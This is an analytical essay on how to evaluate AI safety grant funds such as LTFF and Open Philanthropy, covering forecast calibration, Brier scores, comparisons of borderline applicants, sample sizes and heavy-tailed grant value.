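A fund's success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, which can be what the grantmakers predicted or what happened to similar people who didn't get a grant. Suppose an evaluator scores every grant a fund made and finds that half succeeded. That is a good result if the fund expected one success in ten, but a poor one if it expected nine. If half of the applicants the fund refused also succeeded, its money may have changed very little.

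### How Open Philanthropy records its predictions

Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the funder's practice of making forecasts about its grants to early 2016. The staff member who recommends a grant writes an internal case for it, with an optional section for predictions. Each prediction has a probability, an event and a date. One gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another gave a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusted would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

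If the grant comes up for renewal, the same staff member usually marks the old predictions true or false while investigating how the grant went. Otherwise, Open Philanthropy asks for the scores once the predictions' dates have passed. Longview checks its forecasts only at renewal.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had marked 382 true and 361 false.

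Of the 743 scored predictions, 51% came true, but this isn't a success rate for grants. A write-up might give a very ambitious outcome a 20% chance, and if that outcome doesn't happen, the grant may still have gone as planned. Using the predictions as a baseline requires comparing each outcome with the probability it was given.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

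Imagine a fund that pays three people to write a paper each. Only the first person finishes. Before paying, three grantmakers had each written down how likely each paper was:

| | Paper 1 (finished) | Paper 2 (not finished) | Paper 3 (not finished) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Ben | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.22 |
| Carl | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.49 |

Anna's score, for example, is the average of 0.2², 0.1² and 0.1².

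All three grantmakers expected one paper, and the fund got one. Its success rate matches everyone's expectations and can't show that Anna knew whom to back and Carl didn't. Ben is perfectly calibrated, since a third of the things he called 33% likely happened, but he would be no help in choosing between applicants. He lacks what forecasters call resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. (Nobody could judge Anna's or Carl's calibration from three grants.)

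### Well calibrated but not very discerning

Open Philanthropy's staff were a bit like Ben. Prieto sorts the predictions into ten groups by probability. Merging these into five gives:

| Probability given | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 86 | 17% |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 33% |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 53% |
| Over 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 67% |
| Over 80% | 49 | 80% |

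This is good calibration for people who made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. The predictions with more than 90% confidence are the clearest exception, since only five of the eight came true. Eight is a small number, but if each of these events had been 95% likely, three or more misses would happen less than 1% of the time.

A commenter on Prieto's Effective Altruism Forum post pointed out that the smaller errors also lean towards overconfidence. Very unlikely events happened slightly more often than forecast, and likely ones slightly less often. Prieto then fitted a line to the calibration curve, where a slope of 1 would mean no overconfidence. The 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.77 to just under 1, so the staff were probably a little overconfident in general, not only near 100%.

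Their overall Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get about the same score by predicting 68% for half of the events and 32% for the rest. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, and the community forecast on the prediction site Metaculus averaged 0.15. These two comparisons are rough because the questions were different and the Good Judgment and Metaculus forecasters could update their predictions.

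Prieto thinks the staff would have to spend much more time on each forecast to improve the score, and he isn't sure it would be worth it. A commenter suggested that staff may choose to forecast whatever they are most uncertain about, which would worsen their Brier score even if they were good forecasters. It is hard to say how much of the weak score reflects weak judgement of grants without knowing how staff chose the questions.

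### No separate score for AI

Prieto reports that 75% of Open Philanthropy's focus areas had Brier scores below 0.25, so about a quarter did no better than someone who always forecasts 50%. He doesn't give separate results for AI grants, so AI could be in either group.

There was probably enough data for at least a rough answer. Write-ups had three to eight predictions each, with similar numbers across focus areas. At that rate, the 107 AI grants Grilo counted would have had about 320 to 860 predictions. If staff scored about a quarter of them, as they did across the whole organisation, there would be roughly 80 to 220 scored AI predictions to analyse.

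A separate score would be useful because AI safety research may be harder to predict than other work. Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare staff could predict that a group would help secure more than 20 new pledges to stop using cages, and later count them. A comparable prediction about AI safety research might depend on what one expert thinks of a theory two years later.

The analysis on Coefficient Giving's website still uses figures from March 2022. At that time 1,448 predictions were not yet due, but only 13% of all predictions had horizons of four years or more, so around 1,000 of the 1,448 must have come due since. The funder could now publish results for many more predictions, with a separate row for AI.

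GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), a more recent example from outside AI, covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. GiveWell's researchers were also slightly overconfident. Events they called 10–20% likely, with an average forecast of 17%, happened 25% of the time. Both they and the organisations they funded were often too optimistic about timelines. Some predictions couldn't be resolved on time because they were about the result of GiveWell's own future analysis, which it hadn't done by the deadline. AI safety funders should expect the same problem if they make predictions about research projects, which often run late.

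### What the forecasts cannot fix

The phrase "than expected" in Sempere's codes is ambiguous. Written forecasts would have helped, because the evaluator could have looked up what the grantmaker expected. In an internal document that Prieto quotes, Luke Muehlhauser says one reason to record forecasts is that people easily forget what they expected and how confident they were.

But the staff decide what to predict, so they can choose easy questions, perhaps without noticing, or questions about minor parts of a project where a mistake would be less embarrassing. A grant for research on deceptive AI could have three accurate predictions about hiring and none about whether the research would find anything. Only 2% of Open Philanthropy's predictions were about something bad happening, so Prieto couldn't test whether staff underestimated risks.

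The person who made a prediction usually also scores it, often after talking to the grantee. With a prediction like "The expert will think the work is very good", the scorer could easily interpret a lukewarm email generously. Staff had declined to mark another 115 predictions true or false because the wording was too vague, checking would have taken too long, or the grant hadn't happened. Counting these and 487 overdue predictions, 45% of the predictions ready to score had no verdict. As with Sempere's unknown grants, these may not have turned out like the rest.

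One commenter proposed that a colleague read the write-up and choose the questions. Open Philanthropy was already trying something like this, but Prieto replied in the forum discussion that it would be hard to expand. The colleague needs a lot of context to ask good questions, the investigator has little time to provide it, and much of the information is confidential. Another commenter sometimes rolled a die to set the threshold in a question, such as the number of countries where a grantee will have staff. This easy method would stop people from picking the number they find most comfortable, though they would still choose the subject.

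A funder can also be perfectly calibrated and make bad grants. If it estimates that every project has a 5% chance of achieving anything, and 5% of them do, its forecasts are calibrated, but the grants may still be a waste of money.

### Labelling long shots in advance

The sympathetic commenter wanted funders to label their long shots in advance, which is a simple kind of forecast. A fund could put that label on every grant, so to be testable it would have to come with a probability and a description of what counts as a hit. If a fund gives each long shot a 10% chance of a hit, and the forecast is right and the grants are independent, it has a 35% chance of getting no hits from ten grants, but only a 1.5% chance of getting none from 40. If it gives each a 2% chance, it would need about 150 grants without a hit to have strong evidence against the forecast. LTFF made more than twice that many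 grants in 16 months, so it could have run this test.

*Should EA grantmakers make p(success) public* lists some objections to publishing estimates of a grant's chance of success. Grantees might lose motivation if they learned their funder gave them a 10% chance, and people might start to prefer projects with very high or very low odds for the prestige. A commenter added that most grants don't simply succeed or fail.

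The objection about motivation is serious when grantees are individuals, but a fund could keep the numbers private until the grant ends, or publish only the number of grants at each probability and how many of them succeeded. GiveWell publishes its forecasts on the page for each grant, though its grantees are mostly organisations. For outcomes that aren't yes or no, a grantmaker can write two or three predictions, such as 80% for a finished paper and 15% for another research group building on it.

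LTFF kept numerical ratings, which are similar to forecasts. Bergal and colleagues mention that the fund used them to work out how many of its earlier grants would have failed the stricter bar it adopted in late 2022. Unlike a prediction, a rating can't be marked true or false, but an evaluator with the files could check whether highly rated grants turned out better than those that barely passed. If they didn't, the fund's managers may have been good at finding applicants but were not good at ranking them.

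### What happened to the people who were refused?

Neither forecasts nor outcome codes can show counterfactual impact, even if they cover every grant. If 60% of a fund's grantees are working on AI safety two years later, but so are 55% of equally promising applicants who didn't get a grant, the fund has added only 5 percentage points. The fund can't calculate the 55% from data on its grantees alone.

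Comparing everyone funded with everyone refused would exaggerate the effect of the grants, because a competent fund picks the stronger applicants. It is better to compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. Reviewers' scores aren't precise enough to separate applicants this close, so the two groups should be about equally good, and a gap between their later results should mostly reflect the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, because they look for a jump in results at the line.

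The eight marginal projects in the Future of Life Institute's competition provide only half of this comparison, because nobody reported what happened to the proposals that narrowly missed funding.

Science funders have much better data. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) covers all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

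That implies a typical researcher would have published about 14 papers without the grant and 15 with it. A report based only on funded researchers would have shown only the figure of 15.

Jacob and Lefgren think the effect is small because the market for research funding is competitive, so a good scientist who loses an NIH grant can often get money from someone else. When such a scientist wins the grant, it often pays for work that would have happened anyway, so the $1.7 million figure isn't what a medical research paper costs. The grant also frees up the other funder's money, and whether that is valuable depends on how the other funder spends it.

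### Near misses and narrow wins

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant, worth $1.3 million on average, with 623 who narrowly missed one. All of them applied between 1990 and 2005. Before the decision, the groups were statistically indistinguishable on all 11 measures checked, including earlier publications, citations and institutional reputation.

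In the next five years, 13.3% of the winners' papers were hits, meaning that they were in the top 5% by citations for their field and year. Among the near misses, 16.1% of papers were hits. The two groups published about the same number of papers per person. A funder that looked only at its grantees would have seen that they produced hits at more than two and a half times the normal rate, but not that the near misses had a higher rate.

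The comparison covers only people who later applied for or received NIH money, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over ten years. Perhaps only the most determined people remained. To test this, they removed narrow winners with few hits and many papers until the same share of each group was left. The near misses still did better, so they suggest that an early failure may have improved people's work.

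That seems a little too neat, because the version of the analysis that best handles hidden differences between the groups gives a p-value of 0.041, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The finding about people leaving may be more useful to an AI safety funder. If a $30,000 stipend is meant to keep someone in the field, a fund that counted only papers by people who stayed would miss the stipend's main effect.

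Later funding is another tempting measure, but it has a problem. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a competition in which winners just above the line went on to collect more than twice as much funding as applicants just below it. The winners had more resources for writing new applications, and some of the losers stopped applying. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* likewise found that UK researchers who won an early grant attracted more research income afterwards, but had no other difference in academic output overall. (Women who won did gain more citations and influence than women who didn't.)

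A later grant from a bigger funder may therefore partly result from winning the first one, so it is weaker evidence of good work than it looks.

Those studies had hundreds or thousands of applicants. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* is much closer to LTFF's size. It followed applicants to a medical research training programme. Of 65 funded applicants who stayed in this kind of research, 72% later won NIH funding, compared with 58% of 180 refused applicants. The 14-point gap is only just statistically significant, and the true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 27 points. The two groups published at similar rates, 2.9 papers a year against 2.8. The refused applicants weren't limited to near misses, so the funded applicants may have been stronger from the start.

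### LTFF's borderline applicants

An outsider can't run any version of this comparison on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), because the fund didn't publish the names of people it refused. The nearest substitute is LTFF's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which describes nine fictionalised cases. They range from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of a PhD on making AI systems predictable. Seven of the cases concern AI and two concern biosecurity.

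The post doesn't say which cases were accepted. It introduces them as grants the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, and ends by calling them "at or just below" the threshold. One reader complained that the post omitted what they most wanted to know, and asked whether some applicants would have been accepted if they had requested 10–25% less.

Someone with access to LTFF's files could build a better baseline from refused applicants. The fund's acceptance rate between January 2022 and April 2023 was 50%, excluding desk rejections (applications refused without a full assessment). With 327 paid grants, that rate suggests the fund refused a similar number of applications after a full assessment. The real number may differ, because the fund's monthly figures add up to nearly 1,200 applications, more than its acceptance rates imply.

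The funding bar rose in late 2022, which also created a natural comparison. If 2022 had its proportionate share of the 327 grants, the 28% that would have missed the new bar went to about 65 or 70 people. An evaluator could compare them with applicants who received the same ratings in 2023 and were refused.

This has two weaknesses. Bergal and colleagues had to assume that ratings stayed consistent over time, but the ratings may not have been consistent. People looking for work in AI safety also faced different conditions in 2023, when there was less philanthropic money but much more public interest in AI risk. Comparing people who applied in the same month would avoid the second problem but would include far fewer people.

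Refused applicants also find other funders. Private donors paid for both of the April 2019 projects that LTFF recommended but didn't fund, and in 2022–23 LTFF referred two grants, worth $501,000, to other funders. If many refused applicants get the money anyway, the comparison will show a small effect. That would correctly show that LTFF's decision mattered little to the projects, but it wouldn't show whether the work was worth funding, which a donor considering the whole field might want to know.

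### How many applicants would be enough?

Suppose that the evaluator checks whether each person is working on AI safety two years after applying, and that 40% of borderline applicants would be without any grant. The table gives the approximate number of applicants needed, half just above the bar and half just below, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level:

| True effect of a grant | If no refused applicant finds other money | If a third find equivalent money elsewhere |
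|---|---|---|
| 10 points (40% to 50%) | 770 | 1,750 |
| 20 points (40% to 60%) | 190 | 430 |
| 30 points (40% to 70%) | 80 | 180 |

If a third of refused applicants get equivalent money from other funders, the observed gap between funded and refused applicants shrinks by a third, and the evaluator needs more than twice as many people to detect it.

A useful comparison probably needs about 400 borderline applicants, since a stipend might well raise the chance that someone stays in the field by 20 percentage points, but 30 seems optimistic. If a quarter of the applicants can't be traced, the target rises to nearly 600. Both figures are minimums because they were calculated assuming everyone near the bar is equally good, and adjusting for small differences in ratings would take more people.

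If the fifth of LTFF's accepted and refused applicants closest to the funding cutoff count as borderline, the fund had about 130 borderline applicants in those 16 months, or roughly 100 a year. At its busiest, it would have needed about four years to reach 400. On the same assumptions, the 820 or so grants it has made over its whole life would provide about 330 borderline cases, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. The applicants would also be a mixture of researchers, students and event organisers, for whom two years of continued work on AI safety means different things.

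The comparison would still not measure the effect of LTFF's best grants. An applicant far above the funding bar has no near-identical counterpart just below it, so the result applies only to marginal grants. That is enough for a donor deciding whether to give a bit more, but it can't show whether the fund as a whole was worth the money.

Tracing 430 people at an hour each would take only about 11 weeks of full-time work. The searches should be the same for funded and refused applicants, and ideally the person doing them wouldn't know who got a grant. Otherwise the funded group would look better because the fund had its progress reports. Refused applicants have little reason to answer emails from a fund that turned them down, so the application form should ask for permission to follow up. A small payment might also help.

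A fund could get the cleanest result by choosing at random among applicants near the funding bar. Azoulay and Li (2020), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, argue for randomised trials of grant programmes partly because such trials might help funders improve and demonstrate their impact. Some applicants would dislike having their careers depend on a lottery, but luck already plays a part when managers can barely tell which of two applications is better.

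The Transformative AI Fund is too small to do this alone, since its $1 million seed grant would pay for about 27 grants of LTFF's average size. Several funders would have to agree to ask the same question about applicants' later work and combine their results. Pooling would also show which applicants refused by one funder had received money from another.

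## What a success rate means when a few grants carry most of the value

Comparing borderline applicants leaves out a fund's best grants, and hits-based giving depends on those. Sempere's success rate includes them, but it gives a grant that changed a field the same weight as one that paid for a decent workshop. Partly for this reason, readers of his study disagreed about whether a 30 to 40% success rate was a good or bad result for LTFF.

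### Too few successes or too many?

Sempere found the success rate disappointing but possibly right for hits-based giving. One commenter thought it was so high that LTFF must be taking too little risk, but wasn't sure they would still think so after another hour of thought. Another commenter took the near-even split between good and bad surprises as a sign that the managers had judged their grants' chances well.

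These views rest on different assumptions about how valuable a success is. If all successes are about equally valuable, more successes are better, and 30 to 40% is a bit low. If the most valuable projects are also the least likely to work, a fund with many successes has probably been passing over those projects. The third view leaves out value, so it can't be used to judge whether the grants were good.

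Another commenter wanted to see the same rate for other funders, such as Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and SFF, and pointed out that a rate of 30 to 40% means little to readers who can't see what Sempere classed as a failure. But even if all the funders defined failure the same way, the comparison would favour whichever one took the fewest risks.

### Three funders with 23 grants each

Suppose three funders each make 23 grants, the number Sempere scored, and each grant either succeeds or achieves nothing. The cautious funder's grants each have a 70% chance of success, and each success is worth 1 unit of value. The bold funder's grants each have a 10% chance of a success worth 20 units, and the very bold funder's grants each have a 2% chance of a success worth 100.

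| | Cautious | Bold | Very bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a grant succeeds | 70% | 10% | 2% |
| Value of a success | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Expected number of successes | 16.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Expected total value | 16 | 46 | 46 |
| Chance of no success at all | almost 0% | 9% | 63% |

The expected total value is the number of grants times the chance of success times the value of a success. For the bold funder, this is 23 × 0.1 × 20 = 46.

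The cautious funder has seven times the bold funder's success rate but about a third of the expected value. The bold funder would achieve more about 90% of the time, because a single hit is worth more than the cautious funder's usual total.

The very bold funder is just as good as the bold one on average, but a portfolio of 23 grants usually won't show it. Nearly two times in three, all 23 grants will have failed. For any funder, finding no hits in a portfolio of this size is weak evidence. The true hit rate could still be as high as 12%, since a fund with that rate would have no hits about one time in twenty.

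In the 2024 discussion of the missing video game, one commenter thought one success in every five or ten grants would be fine if the successes were big enough. To match the cautious funder, a success must be worth 3.5 if one grant in five succeeds, 7 if one in ten does, and 35 if one in fifty does.

A near-even split between good and bad surprises would be odd for hits-based giving, as the bold funder's grants illustrate. Each is worth 2 on average. If "expected" means that average, nine in ten of them should do worse than expected, even if the funder's forecasts are perfect. LTFF's split therefore suggests either that its grants weren't this kind of long shot or that Sempere's codes measured something else. The second is at least partly true, because he was asking whether each grant had achieved its purpose.

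### When a low success rate is good news

Sempere replied to the commenter who wanted more risk. He found it strange to think better of a funder because fewer of its grants had worked, and set out what someone would have to believe for this to make sense.

Suppose a funder chooses among grants that are "golden tickets", "sure things" or "duds". Nobody can tell a golden ticket from a dud in advance, but sure things are easy to recognise. A low success rate then suggests that the funder has been avoiding sure things. This is good only if a sure thing is worth much less than the average grant among the golden tickets and duds.

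Suppose a donor thinks a funder is equally likely to be the cautious or the bold one from the imaginary example. The donor expects the funder's next 23 grants to be worth 31, halfway between 16 for the cautious funder and 46 for the bold one. Then the donor learns that only 2 of the funder's last 23 grants succeeded. This is almost certainly the bold funder, so the estimate rises to 46.

A third possibility is a bad funder, whose grants each have a 10% chance of a result worth only 1. If all three funders are equally likely initially, the donor expects about 21 from the next 23 grants. A record of 2 successes in 23 rules out the cautious funder, but it fits the bad funder exactly as well as the bold one. The donor's estimate therefore rises only to 24, and it would fall if bad funders were much more common than bold ones. The size of the two successes would immediately show the donor which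 funder it was, but a success rate doesn't include it.

Sempere also doubted that real projects are much like golden tickets, which either win or achieve nothing. His example was GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The case for its usefulness is fairly solid, so he would expect its impact to range widely, with small effects common and very large ones rare. He would think less of such an organisation if it failed repeatedly. If it had some successes, he would raise his estimates of both its average impact and how much its impact varies.

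Another commenter asked how a single success could change an estimate of variation. Sempere answered with an example from chess. Someone who beats Magnus Carlsen might be one of the ten best players in the world, or might be an erratic player who is extremely good on his best days, like Vasyl Ivanchuk, then ranked 56th. One win makes both explanations more likely. Similarly, an excellent result might come from a grantee who is reliably good or from one who is usually disappointing and occasionally brilliant, and a funder might want to back either again.

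The commenter who had wanted more risk agreed with Sempere about GovAI, but could still imagine a lower success rate being good news, depending on how success is defined. The commenter conceded that their first reaction was probably a mistake in this case, because the share of grants that do better or worse than expected has no simple implication in models like these.

This commenter also pointed out that Sempere's table is consistent with a single grant producing 99% of the impact. If 22 of the grants were worth 1 each, the remaining one would have to be worth about 2,200. It could even be one of the three coded "not as successful as hoped for", because a very ambitious project can fall well short of its goal and still outdo everything else in the portfolio. The commenter guessed that the best grants were in fact among those coded "more successful than expected". That seems likely, but the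 table isn't enough to confirm it.

### The Pareto distribution

In the same exchange, the commenter gave a hypothetical example of expecting the best 20% of grants to produce 80% of the total value and then finding that they produced only 50%. A Pareto distribution, a standard model for very unequal outcomes, shows roughly how much these two cases differ.

In a Pareto distribution, the share of grants worth more than some amount x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and α controls how quickly large values become rare. If α is 1.16, 45% of the grants above any given size are also above twice that size, compared with 30% if α is 1.76. A lower α means more very large successes and a more unequal portfolio.

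If α is above 1, the best 20% of grants hold 0.2^(1−1/α) of the total. That share is the commenter's 80% when α is about 1.16, and 50% when α is about 1.76.

| | Top 20% hold 80% | Top 20% hold 50% |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1.16 | 1.76 |
| Share of value held by the top 1% | 53% | 14% |
| Share of grants worth more than the average grant | 10% | 23% |
| Increase in number of grants needed to halve the typical error in the average | about 150 times | 5 times |

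The last row matters most for estimating what a fund's average grant is worth. With ordinary data, such as people's heights, an evaluator can halve the error by collecting four times as many cases. This rule requires the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to be finite. In a Pareto distribution with α of 2 or less, the variance is infinite because the rare large values are so extreme that the measured spread keeps growing as more cases come in. The average still settles down if α is above 1, but very slowly.

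LTFF made roughly 820 grants in its lifetime, about 36 times as many as the 23 Sempere scored. If someone valued all 820 instead of 23, the typical error in the average would shrink by nearly 80% in the less unequal case, but by only about 40% in the more unequal one.

The model oversimplifies by giving every grant some positive value, when real grants can achieve nothing or do harm. The value of a real grant is also limited, so the variance in any actual portfolio is finite. But an evaluator with a few dozen grants would run into the same problem long before reaching that limit.

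### A more equal world, missed outliers or bad luck

Suppose an evaluator expects the top fifth of grants to hold 80% of the value and finds that they hold 50%. The commenter saw three possible explanations:

- Results in this field are less unequal than the evaluator thought.
- The funder systematically misses the most valuable projects.
- The funder was unlucky this time.

The right response depends on which explanation is true. If value is spread more evenly across the field, the fund should worry less about long shots and more about getting ordinary projects to succeed. If the fund is missing outliers, it should change how it picks grants. If it has been unlucky, it should carry on and perhaps look for ways to make more bets. The commenter suggested that it could spend less time assessing marginal applications and more time attracting good ones.

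A small portfolio's results look almost the same whether the fund was unlucky or its managers turned down the outliers. In the more unequal Pareto distribution, the top 1% of projects hold 53% of the value. A fund that picks 23 projects at random from it has about a 79% chance of getting none of that top 1%. Without those projects, the top fifth's share of the remaining value falls from 80% to 59%, so a much more equal result than expected would be quite normal. A fund whose managers always turned down such projects would show the same 59%.

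Pooling more grants helps to separate poor selection from bad luck. If LTFF's 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023 were a random draw, there would be only a 4% chance that none came from the top 1%. An evaluator who searched all of them and found no outlier would have good reason to suspect the fund's selection, provided outliers are that common in the field. Finding outliers among the rejected applicants would be even stronger evidence of poor selection.

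The commenter worried most about the second explanation. A fund that sticks to projects that look typical or safe excludes the best ones, and might do worse than a lottery among all applicants. In the Pareto model, excluding the top 1% of projects lowers the average value of the rest to 48% of the original average. To match the lottery, the fund would then have to choose projects worth, on average, more than twice the average of those remaining.

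The commenter thought it implausible that LTFF did this badly, at least if the lottery included all the applications the fund rejects without a full assessment. That seems right, since many of those applications are presumably hopeless. Sempere thought a portfolio full of unusually easy-to-assess projects would be one sign of such a problem, and that LTFF had perhaps moved in that direction, but not much.

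Outliers don't always look promising at the start. In Manifold's published scores for another grant round, the judge had misjudged both the project that first looked like a scam and one he thought was too geeky for its makers to ever finish. He also doubted that the investors in that round, including himself, had been very good at picking the eventual winners. A fund that required everyone to be comfortable with an application might well have refused both projects.

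### How unequal are real results?

No one appears to have valued every grant in an AI safety portfolio. The closest evidence so far comes from the group of about 15 ACX Grants to would-be companies, because companies have market valuations. By Alexander's figures, the three companies known to be worth more than $1 million are worth about $41 million in total, using the lower of his two valuations for Valuebase.

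Those three are a fifth of the group. They would hold all of the value if the other 12 were worthless, and 77% if each of the 12 were worth just under $1 million. Manifold alone would hold 54% in the first case and 42% in the second. The top fifth's share would therefore be close to the commenter's 80% or above it.

This evidence comes from only three companies with rough valuations. A startup can also grow in ways that a workshop or a year of someone's research cannot, so AI safety grants may be less unequal in value than startups. They could also be more unequal if the field's progress depends on a handful of ideas.

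The Timaeus grant on Manifund's platform suggests that value varies greatly between grants. The merged organisation later received $160 million, which is 31 times what all the regrantors had given to all 201 projects. Measured by later funding, this one project would probably outweigh the rest of the portfolio combined. Later funding is a flawed measure, and the regrantors deserve only part of the credit, but even a tenth of the $160 million would be three times everything they gave.

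In a portfolio like this, the quality of a typical grant is a poor guide to the total value. The judge in Manifold's scores thought that the first round of ACX Grants had chosen better grantees than his own round, "at least in terms of median grantee quality". (He added that the first round gave more money, which may have attracted more serious applicants.) But a round with a worse median grantee, the one in the middle when grantees are ranked by quality, could still be far more valuable because of one exceptional project.

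### Finding and measuring the hits

The simplest improvement to Sempere's codes would be an extra category at the top for grants that were "extremely more successful than expected", which a commenter suggested. The commenter argued that, for deciding whether LTFF should take more risk, all that matters is whether the fund gets any grant into that category. Sempere replied that he too would have liked more categories, and that ignoring total value was one of the things he liked least about his study.

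An extra category would help, but it should be based on how valuable the result was, not on how it compared with expectations. Otherwise a modest project that greatly exceeded a low expectation would go into the top category, and an enormously valuable project that disappointed its funder would not.

A top category also hides differences within it. Wang and colleagues counted a paper by an NIH applicant as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations, so a paper that barely qualified counted as much as one that changed medicine. It would be better to sort grants into broad bands by value, such as less than the grant's cost, 1 to 10 times the cost, 10 to 100 times, and more than 100 times. These would be guesses, but an evaluator who can't decide whether a grant was worth 20 or 50 times its cost can still put it in the 10 to 100 band.

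Estimates for ordinary grants can be quite rough. Suppose that, of 23 equal-sized grants, 20 were worth their cost, two were worth 10 times their cost, and one was worth 300 times its cost. The total value is 340 times the cost of one grant. Undervaluing all 20 ordinary grants by half would make the total 3% too low, while undervaluing the best grant by half would make it 44% too low. Evaluators should therefore spend most of their time on the few grants that might be exceptional.

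The staff who oversaw LTFF's early grants looked back informally at those that had been controversial or seemed particularly good or bad, and they thought many grants were too small to justify a detailed review. That is a sensible use of time if someone also checks the other grants briefly. Otherwise the fund will find only the outliers it happens to hear about, and some important work may be little known outside a small group of researchers.

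Pooling several rounds makes it more likely that the portfolio contains a hit at all. If one grant in 50 is a hit, the chances look like this:

| Portfolio | Grants | Chance of no hit |
|---|---|---|
| Grants Sempere scored | 23 | 63% |
| All four rounds, November 2018 to November 2019 | about 56 | 32% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | 0.1% |

Adding the two later 2019 rounds would also bring in Roam, the company that one commenter had suggested as a possible enormous success.

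Pooling results from different rounds obscures changes in the fund. Sempere notes that LTFF's first two rounds, under Nick Beckstead, went mostly to established organisations, while the rounds he scored were more speculative and run by a different team. Commenters warned him that the fund had changed again by 2021. A pooled result could show whether donations had been worthwhile over the years, but a donor deciding whether to trust the current managers needs results for the grants those managers made.

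Codes that rate grants against expectations would be especially hard to pool. In the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 report, the manager who was most excited about a grant usually wrote its summary. Comparing results with those summaries would measure each grant against the hopes of its keenest supporter, so many grants would seem disappointing even if the fund's managers were well calibrated as a group. Estimates of value would avoid this problem.

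### Can hits-based giving fail?

If a fund can explain every failure as an unsuccessful bet, it seems that no success rate could count against it, as one critic complained about LTFF in 2024. Another commenter, who liked the approach, said that hits-based giving makes sense only if a fund sometimes has hits, and asked, "are we hitting?"

The complaint is fair when a fund never specifies how often it expects a hit or how large a hit has to be. Once it does, anyone can calculate what the portfolio needs to contain. LTFF paid out $12.16 million for its 327 grants in 2022–23, or about $37,000 each. Suppose the grants that weren't hits achieved nothing:

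- If one grant in 10 was a hit, there should be about 33 hits, each as valuable as $372,000 of donations to the donors' next-best option.
- If one in 50 was a hit, there should be six or seven, each worth about $1.9 million.
- If one in 100 was a hit, there should be about three, each worth about $3.7 million.

A donor could reasonably ask LTFF's managers which of these hit rates they had in mind and which grants were the hits. If they answered "one in 50" and couldn't name any hits, the approach would have failed, since the chance of getting no hits at that rate is about 0.1%.

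The evaluator of the video game grant said that his own organisation had wasted many years of engineering work on failed projects, but that its successes had more than made up for them. This may well be true, but to assess the defence, a donor would need to know which successes he meant and roughly what he thought they were worth.

A fund could also record its hopes for its grants with less effort. *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?* proposes that managers forecast whether they will still be "very excited" about a grant after 12, 24 and 120 months, and whether they will be "extremely excited". A fund that expects to be very excited about most of its grants and extremely excited about almost none is taking little risk. If the managers are well calibrated, their forecasts could also show whether they are too cautious or not cautious enough.

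The proposal acknowledges that managers could talk themselves into staying excited about a grant. Someone who championed a grant may be reluctant to admit ten years later that it was dull, so an outside judge would be better for at least some grants. According to the proposal, the forecasts would mainly help managers improve and be less useful for explaining their views to the public.

LTFF's managers also considered splitting the fund in two. A high-risk fund would have supported mainly individuals and projects that only people with a lot of background knowledge could judge, and a medium-risk fund would have given more to organisations and people with a track record. The split would have made evaluation easier, because a 20% success rate might be fine for the high-risk fund but alarming for the medium-risk one. It would also have stopped managers from reclassifying a failed safe bet as a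 long shot.

The value of the hits is the hardest part to test. If a fund claims that one research grant was worth $50 million, outsiders have no market price to check this against, so a fund could still make a poor portfolio look good by exaggerating its best result. This would be harder if several outside experts valued the claimed hits independently. They would often disagree, as experts did over LTFF's grants for work on sparse autoencoders, but a donor could at least see whether the portfolio was worth its cost under the lower estimates.

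Even a single long shot can be a mistake if success would be worth too little for the odds. The evaluator of the $100,000 grant for the stop button video game valued *Universal Paperclips*, a much more successful game than most developers could hope to make, at more than $100,000. If the stop button game had a 10% chance of doing as well and was otherwise worthless, that success would have had to be worth at least $1 million for the grant to break even. His guess was only a minimum, so he may have believed the true value was that high, but "more than $100,000" isn't enough to justify the grant.
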